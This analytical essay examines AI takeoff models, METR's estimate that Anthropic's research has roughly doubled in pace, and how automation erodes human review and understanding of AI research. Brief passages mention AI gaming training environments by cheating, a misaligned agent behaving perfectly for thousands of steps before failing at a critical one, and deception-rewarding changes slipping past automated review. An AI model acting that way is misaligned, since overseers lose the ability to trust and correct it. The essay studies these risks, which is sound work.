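The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its model in December 2025. The model simulates a leading company's progress through a series of milestones. The number of experiments the company can run depends on its computing power and its programmers, human or AI, while research taste determines how much it learns from each experiment. The resulting software improvements raise effective compute, which improves the AI systems' coding and research taste.

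The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A later one, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both definitions depend on which the company would find more productive, so an AI could meet either one while producing work that nobody understood.

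*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two changes made in August, including a new way of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2x today and 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. He assumes that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

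The other change was to simulate the company's training runs. In the earlier version, software improvements took effect without a training run. Adding this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely, as expected from Ord's argument about generation time. Lifland and colleagues also clarified that their forecasts are conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible, so the forecasts don't cover a company that pauses for three months to study a new model.

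In November, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress than in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this implied an acceleration factor of 1.7 from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. They threw out the simulated runs that didn't match the new estimate and made new forecasts from the rest. They considered several explanations for the miss but couldn't reach strong conclusions about which was right.

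To their credit, they are open about this, but the revised forecasts still come from a model with a known error that nobody has yet located. The model predicted too little acceleration, so the error doesn't support the view that takeoff models overestimate it.

### Would a shortage of chips slow research down?

The strongest technical objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AIs doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Erdil and Barnett made this objection in 2025. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure how easily extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power.

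Two versions of the model gave opposite results. In the baseline version, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so adding many more AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. The other version accounted for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models. In that version, labour and computing power were strong complements, so more of one was nearly useless without more of the other.

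Suppose a company's chips can run ten full-scale experiments a month. If progress depends on those experiments, even a million AI researchers can't run more than ten a month. But if small experiments are nearly as informative, the researchers can design thousands of them and find ways to run each one with less computing power. Whitfill and Wu's data on computing power and wages were too limited to show which case is closer to the truth.

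One reply from defenders of the software explosion is to accept the shortage and reduce r accordingly, as Eth and Davidson did. Their reduced range still extends to 2, so on their figures the shortage makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

AI could also choose experiments better. If its research taste improves beyond the human level, a company could learn much more from ten experiments a month than it does now. The AI Futures Model includes this effect, while Tadepalli's model leaves out both this effect and the computing power that experiments use. Nobody knows how far research taste can improve, or how much of it comes from having already run many experiments.

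Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. This is a better response to the worry that some tasks will stay with people than to the worry about chips, because automating a task doesn't create chips. Their economic feedback could help with chips, since a richer economy can buy more of them.

AI could also improve chips. Davidson and colleagues think it about 75% likely that progress would accelerate if AI were improving both software and chip designs, compared with 50% for software alone. But if the company also needs new factories, that would largely rule out a fast takeoff, because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, according to the figures in *GATE*.

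The dispute remains open, and Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials that would help settle it. The answer also affects how much human review slows research. If experiments already have to wait for chips, people can check earlier results in the meantime with little delay, but if chips aren't the limit, the same review is more likely to hold up the next round of research.

### Where human review appears

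Some of these models leave out human review. Eth and Davidson start with AI doing all the research, which would include any checking, and software progress in GATE depends on spending. Davidson's 2023 model and those of Tadepalli and of Cunningham and colleagues include review implicitly, as part of the work that AI can't yet do. If only people could check results, checking would hold back research in these models like any other task that AI couldn't do.

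How much human checking would hold research back depends on how far other work can make up for a lack of it. Suppose, in Tadepalli's model, that checking makes up 10% of research work and AI never learns to do it. If nothing could make up for a lack of checking, research output could never exceed ten times what the human staff would produce alone, because moving everyone into checking would increase the amount of checking only tenfold. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far tasks can replace each other, the limit is about 370 times. At that limit, people do ten times as much checking as before on 370 times as much research, so each result gets about a thirty-seventh as much checking. The model still counts the whole increase as a gain in output.

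That may be a reasonable way to treat debugging, where more attempts can partly make up for less care, but it works badly for alignment verification. Tadepalli assumes that the company assigns its staff to maximize research output. Catching a bug that would have ruined an experiment adds to that output, but spending a month confirming that a new AI system has the intended aims adds nothing, so nobody in Tadepalli's model would do this work. The model therefore implicitly includes only the checking that makes research more productive.

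*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) comes closest to including review explicitly. It borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where it means the number of people one patient infects. If the number for AI research is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The number depends on how much better AI could help research, how fast further progress gets harder, and what fraction of the potential gain reaches the next model through evaluation, training and deployment. Burtsev lists human review among the things that can reduce this fraction as the volume of research rises.

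In one of his scenarios, the reproduction number peaks slightly above 1. If review and the other steps never let through more than half of the potential gain, the number would stay at or below 0.75, and improvements would die away instead of building on each other. A review that lengthens the cycle also slows the whole process, because an improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle, however fast the research within a cycle becomes.

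But in Burtsev's simulations the surviving fraction depends only on how capable the AI is, and it rises steadily from a half towards one, so review never gets harder as output grows, even though he says it could. The fraction also measures only gains in capability, so a change that made the next model more capable but less trustworthy would count as a complete success.

| Model | Is human review a separate input? | Can it limit the rate of progress? | Does any output describe alignment or how well people check it? |
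|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | No, implicit among tasks AI can't yet do | Yes, until AI can do them | No |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | No, AI does all the research | No | No |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | No, implicit where automation is partial | Only if automation of tasks is slow | No |
| *GATE* | No, software research depends on spending | Only if a user makes spending less effective | No |
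| AI Futures Model | No, implicit in the work of human staff | Only through work AI can't yet do, since forecasts assume the fastest feasible pace | No |
| Tadepalli | No, implicit among human-only tasks | Yes, if the human-only share shrinks too slowly | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | No, implicit in research labour | Yes, if labour becomes the bottleneck | No |
| Burtsev | Partly, as one influence on the fraction of gains that survive | Yes | No |

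Some modellers raise concerns about alignment that the last column doesn't show. Ord warns that faster AI progress could outrun safety research, and that one misaligned system could corrupt all its successors, before he sets risks aside to concentrate on growth. In the post that revised their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher. Both warnings are separate judgements that the equations neither support nor contradict. Someone who takes the probability of a fast takeoff from one of these models therefore has to estimate the probability of failed verification in some other way, and can't use the model to estimate how strongly the two are linked.

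## How fast research can go while people still check it

A formula from computing, much simpler than any takeoff model, shows how far careful review would hold research back. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that adding processors to a computer helps less and less, because part of every program has to run one step at a time. The same reasoning applies to a company whose agents do most of the research quickly while people do the rest at their old pace.

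### Amdahl's law applied to research

Suppose a company's research project used to take 100 days, and people still do 20 days of that work. AI does the other 80 days of work ten times faster, in 8 days. The project now takes 28 days, so the company is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the company could be at most five times as fast.

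In general, if a share s of the original work time stays human and AI does the rest a times faster, the project takes s + (1 − s)/a of its original time. The speed-up is therefore:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

As a grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero. The speed-up gets closer to 1/s but can never exceed it.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 human days go on review and 5 on choosing problems and setting direction. These figures are invented, although Anthropic also describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If the company hands review over to AI, s falls from 20% to 5%:

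| How many times faster AI does its share (a) | Speed-up if people review (s = 20%) | Speed-up if they don't (s = 5%) | Gain from handing over review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 7% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 93% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 250% |
| No limit | 5 | 20 | 300% |

As AI gets faster, companies gain more by dropping human review, because review takes up a larger share of the project's time. Review accounts for a fifth of the project's 73 days when a is 1.5, and more than half of its time when a is 10. Skipping review altogether would save even more time than giving it to AI, with speed-ups of 1.7 and 7.7 in those two cases.

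A company can easily review research carefully when review slows it down by 7%. Its doing so is weak evidence that it will continue when review halves its speed. By then, its AI will also be more capable and the AI's mistakes more dangerous. The company would have less incentive to cut back on review if experiments already had to wait for chips.

### When review prevents a fast takeoff

Whether this limit prevents a fast takeoff depends on how much research a takeoff requires. Suppose that going from human-level AI researchers to far better ones would take ten years at the old pace. If people keep 20% of the work, it would still take at least two years, however good the AI is. If they keep 5% and AI does the rest 19 times faster, it would take one year.

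But if the same advance needed only three years of research at the old pace, a company could keep full review and still finish within a year by using AI that did its share of the work six times faster. Careful review therefore makes a fast takeoff less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In the ten-year case, if the company keeps human review, automation makes research several times faster but doesn't bring a fast takeoff, and people still check the work. Dropping review makes a fast takeoff possible but also removes the human check. How strongly fast takeoff and weaker checks are linked in this case therefore depends on what companies decide about review, as well as on what AI can do.

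This differs from the usual way of applying Amdahl's law to AI. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses the law to argue against the fast takeoff in the *AI 2027* scenario, since the part of research that AI speeds up least would hold back the rest. One answer, in the discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, is that the scenario's milestones already allow for this. An AI counts as a superhuman researcher only if it beats people at every research task, including the one that would otherwise be the bottleneck.

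That is a fair answer for tasks that AI can't yet do, because their share shrinks as AI improves, but it doesn't work for review. A company might want people to check the research even when AI could check it better, so that someone other than the AI judges the AI's work. The human share would then stay the same until somebody decided to cut it.

### How fixed is the human share?

The formula assumes that the amount of work in a project is fixed and that the same number of people check it one piece at a time. In practice, people can check one project while agents work on the next. With enough agents, reviewers in the example would never wait, and the company would complete a project every 20 days. It would reach its fivefold limit sooner but still couldn't exceed it.

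Hiring could raise the limit. A company could check twice as many projects if it found twice as many reviewers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI is eroding the junior jobs in which people learn to check work, and cites a 16% fall in early-career employment in the fields most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed fields. Reviewers would also have less to check if AI chose experiments better.

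The limit also depends on how long each review takes. If AI tools halved the 15 days of review in the example, the limit would rise from 5 to 8. If the material became so unfamiliar that review took twice as long, the limit would instead fall to 2.9.

*A practical guide to risk-based code review*, by the software vendor Cortex, describes a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco in which reviewers caught far fewer defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, one person would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read the 100,000-line compiler that Carlini's 16 agents wrote in two weeks.

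More reliable agents should need less checking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models the human effort of specifying, checking and correcting an agent's work. In the simulations, a more capable agent cut this effort by more than half, but doubling the size of a task still doubled the effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from the model's assumptions. It might not hold if agents learned during a task or software could check the results.

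Liang's model also shows how people could check work in batches. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its supervisor wants at least an 80% chance that a batch contains no mistakes, she has to check after every 22 steps. If the agent gets 99.9% of steps right, she can check every 223 steps, about a tenth as often. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are random and independent, and a misaligned agent could behave perfectly for thousands of steps and then fail at one that mattered.

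Sampling seems to provide even more checking for the time it takes. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would each involve a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, so 17 audits a quarter would take about 26 hours, plus the auditors' preparation. A failed audit would pause any release that depended on the work. However, staff can pass only if they already understand what they are responsible for, and gaining that understanding takes considerable time, which the 26 hours don't include. Bodkin and colleagues hope the prospect of an audit will make people put in this time, and cite experimental evidence that people check more carefully when they feel accountable.

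Companies could also restrict human review to high-stakes decisions. If people in the example reviewed only the riskiest tenth of the work, s would be 6.5%. With AI ten times faster at the rest, the speed-up would be 6.3, close to the 6.9 the company would get with no human review. I would accept this for most software, but it depends on reviewers knowing which tenth is riskiest. In the earlier example, thirty of a thousand practice environments rewarded cheating, and no single one would have looked like a high-stakes decision.

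The same standard of review can slow one kind of research much more than another, because s differs between them. Suppose people need to do 2% of the work when a program can score the results, and 30% when assessing the results takes judgement. The first kind of research could then speed up at most 50 times, and the second 3.3 times. If more of alignment research depends on judgement, a company's capability research could still pull ahead even if the company reviews everything carefully. The company would then have to hold back new models until the alignment work caught up.

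### What Anthropic did about its review bottleneck

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it had already run into Amdahl's law, because human code review had become "a new bottleneck" as more code moved through the company. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports similar trouble at other companies and discusses a study of 655 firms.

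*the final bottleneck*, an essay on software development, describes two responses to this problem. One is to limit how many proposed changes come in, as the open-source project Pi does by automatically closing those from untrusted contributors. The other is to let machines do the reviewing.

Anthropic mostly chose to have machines do the checking. By June, an automated Claude reviewer was reading every proposed change before it could be merged into the main code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful because Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds as well. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* adds that engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This low rate of false alarms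 does not show how many bugs the tool misses.

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has since gone further. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that the team moved most of the reading to machines because reading every line had become "incredibly difficult if not impossible". A change now goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the earlier work.
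2. Several agents look for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security.
3. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person.
4. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly undo a change that causes trouble.

The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in incidents or undone changes. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%.

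This is decent evidence that a company can cut human review of ordinary software without making the software less reliable. It is also what one would expect if automation improved both speed and checking. But the total number of faulty changes may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the share undone fell by exactly 40%, the team would have undone 20% more changes than before.

In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that its bottleneck was now the infrastructure for storing, building and testing code. It was merging over 30,000 changes a day across the company, up from about 2,500 in May. Unless staff spent more time on review, each change got, on average, less than a tenth as much human attention as in May. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that by November, METR could find no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That month,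 Anthropic also began offering automated review more widely through a set of agents, which Smith (2026) describes in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*.

A weakness of the Claude Code process is that the reviewers may share the author's blind spots. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) points out that every AI reviewer Anthropic describes is Claude. The developer's own records include 51 cases in which another company's model reviewed a change after Claude had, and in 29 of them the second model found a serious bug. These numbers are rough, because a single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. But they suggest that five votes from one model are worth less than five from independent reviewers.

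The other weakness is that the team measures incidents and undone changes, which reflect only the faults that somebody notices. Wang writes that code review has two jobs, finding faults and building a shared understanding of the code, and these counts don't measure the second. That may be enough for a coding tool, since users complain when it breaks, but alignment verification depends much more on people understanding how a model was made. A change to training data that slightly rewarded deception might pass every test and cause no incident, so nobody would have a reason to undo it.

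## How much faster AI research has become

Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but its models weren't improving eight times as fast. In the best outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and that most of the current acceleration came from AI.

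### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), computing power for training, staff numbers and AI use. As Lorica points out, the team didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

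METR's headline figure compares the current pace with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It is a judgement about tasks with clear criteria for success, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

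Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year of former progress would still take about eleven months. The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

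METR's estimate also depends on its comparison period. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, almost exactly when that period starts, so the field as a whole was already progressing quickly. METR still lists an unusually slow earlier rate of progress at Anthropic as one reason its estimate could be too high.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that no figures are public for individual stages of model training. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were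 uncertain how to interpret much of it.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. One reason to trust it is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming what it already believed. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

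### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which agrees with the AI Futures Project's calculation.

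AI can roughly double the pace of progress while people are still needed for the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet do major work on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, though researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that 80% is too high because METR ruled out only training compute as a cause, and not the chips that researchers use for experiments. Researchers who can test ideas faster need more chips to test them on, so a sensible company would buy them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group:

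software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do and the company also doubles their computing power, software progress doubles, with roughly 55% of the credit going to AI and 45% to the extra chips. METR's 80% would then split into 44% for AI and 36% for chips. The weak point is the assumption that extra chips always cost the same. If they get more expensive as the company diverts them from serving customers, the company will add fewer, and more of the credit should go to AI. But for AI to get credit for the full 80%, the cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of research compute, which seems steep.

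This objection weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion more than it weakens the idea of a shared cause. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic added the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, which would make automation a cause of both parts of the 80%. But if part of the acceleration needed extra chips, Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence of what AI could do without them.

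METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead for the next year, including in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can simply add more computing power. One Anthropic researcher reported being limited by ideas and computing power but no longer by code. Outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR searched for bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted the analysis. If METR is right, though, human review wasn't about to hold research back either.

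### Was it already a factor of two in August?

Whether progress is slightly less or slightly more than twice as fast matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

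In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

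METR was right about this. The uncertainty in these estimates is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so a public statement that put the figure on one side of 2 implied a precision that Anthropic didn't have. Anthropic also had less evidence than before. A security blogger observed in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models scored too close to the maximum on its best tests of AI research tasks for the tests to be informative.

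The disagreement was more about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold than about how dangerous its models were. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the November evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. Early that month, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

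### Why a fourfold uplift doesn't mean fourfold progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked its staff how much more they produced with AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. A month later, it reported that its overall progress was still much less than twice as fast. Both figures can be right, because staff were estimating labour uplift, which is only one of the things that determine the acceleration factor.

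In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt says a true fourfold uplift would require AI to be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought this very unlikely. By his formula, a fourfold uplift with no extra chips would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with a speedup "well short" of two.

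Cotra estimates the uplift in research labour needed to double the pace of all capability progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which better research doesn't speed up, so algorithmic progress has to become two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and chips. If they matter equally, doubling its pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is now about tenfold, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

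### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

Such self-reports deserve caution. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how the questions were framed.

In METR's own survey, the estimated gains depended heavily on whether the question asked about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, about both. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour may save a week of manual work, but the dashboard adds little value if the project barely needed one.

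Respondents to METR's survey put their increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The trend may be more reliable than the levels, because people who exaggerate consistently can still get the direction right. But only about 2% of those METR emailed replied, and heavy users of AI reported larger gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

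An experiment METR ran in early 2025 gives the clearest reason for doubt. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that AI no longer slows developers down, but developers may still misjudge its effect because it is hard to estimate how long a task would have taken without it.

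METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but it couldn't get a reliable answer. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

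In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first experiment and 4% less for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the missing tasks and people were those AI helped most. As AI becomes more useful, the results of such experiments will matter more, but fewer people will agree to work without AI, so the experiments will be harder to run.

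### Working backwards from lines of code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, avoided self-reports by starting from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, though not all of his colleagues agree with him. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and coding and other work contribute equally to research, then labour uplift is the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

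The answer hardly changes with how well extra code can make up for other work, such as thinking or discussing results. If extra code makes up for little, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for total output to rise eightfold. If it makes up for a lot, they spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output:

| How well extra code makes up for other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
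|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The quality of the code matters more. AI may write more lines for the same function, and METR's first experiment gave a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Kwa gets an uplift of about two after adjusting for this and for AI speeding up unimportant code the most. If half of the remaining code was also barely useful, his simple formula would give only about 1.5. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

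Kwa's figure is well below the four to ten that Cotra thinks a doubling would require, but it covers only coding, and only the period up to June, before Anthropic had its latest models. Extra chips could also explain part of the difference. In Tadepalli's version, where research compute grows in step with labour uplift, an uplift of two is enough to double software progress. Anthropic's true acceleration may also be nearer 1.4 than 2.

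### Whether safety research has kept up

METR examined only one company. The figure of 1.4 combines Anthropic's models with those of other developers, so it doesn't show how much the other developers have accelerated. METR would like to run its survey inside several major AI companies, which would at least make their staff's answers comparable.

Benchmark scores also don't measure progress on work that is hard to score. Epoch AI warned in its analysis of the 2024 acceleration that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Many of the judgements in alignment research are hard to verify.

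METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety research, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Even a completed check would have measured only how computing power was divided. Safety research could receive its full share and still speed up less, because more of it depends on human judgement. If, for example, capabilities now advanced twice as fast as before and safety research 1.25 times as fast, each step in capability would come with over a third less safety research than it used to.

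## How much of the research people still do and read

Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, but people may still read and understand some of the code it writes. The share of research that AI performs, the share that people review and the share that people understand can all change separately.

Suppose a team finishes 100 pieces of work in a month. AI does 90 of them, people read 60, and someone on the team could explain and defend 30, so AI's share is 90%, the reviewed share is 60%, and the human-legible share is 30%. If AI did all 100 pieces and people read every one, AI's share and the human-legible share could both rise. Companies publish a lot about how much work AI does, but very little about how much of it people review or understand.

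### What the code figures count

Anthropic could attribute 80% of the lines of code it merged in May 2026 to Claude. Before Claude Code's release in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The true figure is probably higher, because the attribution system misses some lines and other software generated some of the rest. The company's leaders have put it at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

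AI's share of the work can rise because AI takes over people's work or because it does extra work. Code merged per engineer was eight times its 2024 level, so people could have written 1.6 times as much code themselves as in 2024 even while Claude wrote 80% of the total. They probably didn't write that much, and one employee had written no code for about five months. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic gives the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

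A comment on a Redwood Research post objects to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Another Redwood Research post guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Anthropic also estimates Claude's success rate, counting a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and it may miss the same mistakes as the first. A user who never checks the result also makes no corrections, so the rate could rise partly because people are paying less attention.

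### Who picks the better next step?

Much of research is deciding what to try next, and a person who makes those decisions at least knows why each experiment was run. Anthropic tested whether Claude could make them, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked a point in each session where the researcher took a detour, and asked various Claude models to propose a next step based only on the work up to then. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

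Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. To check whether the judge simply favoured AI, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won about 20% of the time.

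The two results suggest roughly what a fairer comparison would show. If half of a researcher's decisions were like the first set and half like the second, Claude would win about 42% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the decisions were detours. That seems unlikely for a competent researcher, though many ordinary decisions probably belong in neither set. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone because it compares two models on the same moments.

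### How many tasks AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which uses broader measures than lines of code. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it allocates computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude now leads about a quarter of that research.

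"Leads" comes from the scale that Epoch AI proposed in June:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example with lookups or polishing text | Work as they did before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Direct most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
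| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Only level 2 explicitly has people reviewing everything, and at level 4 they can approve work they don't understand. The chart therefore shows how Anthropic divides work between people and AI, but not how well people understand the work Claude leads.

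Anthropic's chart also shows how the percentage of tasks at each level has changed over time. Lifland and colleagues extended that trend in November and found it reaches a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. Their extrapolation doesn't account for automation speeding up progress, so that date could be too late. It could also be too early if the remaining tasks are harder to automate than the ones AI already leads.

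Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and warns that one would need to know which tasks matter for an intelligence explosion. Its example is a memo summarising the key findings, which automated researchers might not need if they can communicate in other ways. A company could then fully automate its research without automating the memo, even though the memo might be one of the most important tasks on the list for human understanding.

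### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the company's models were writing or co-writing a similar percentage of its code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. This is a looser claim than Anthropic's, because "co-writing" could include a lot of code that people mostly wrote themselves.

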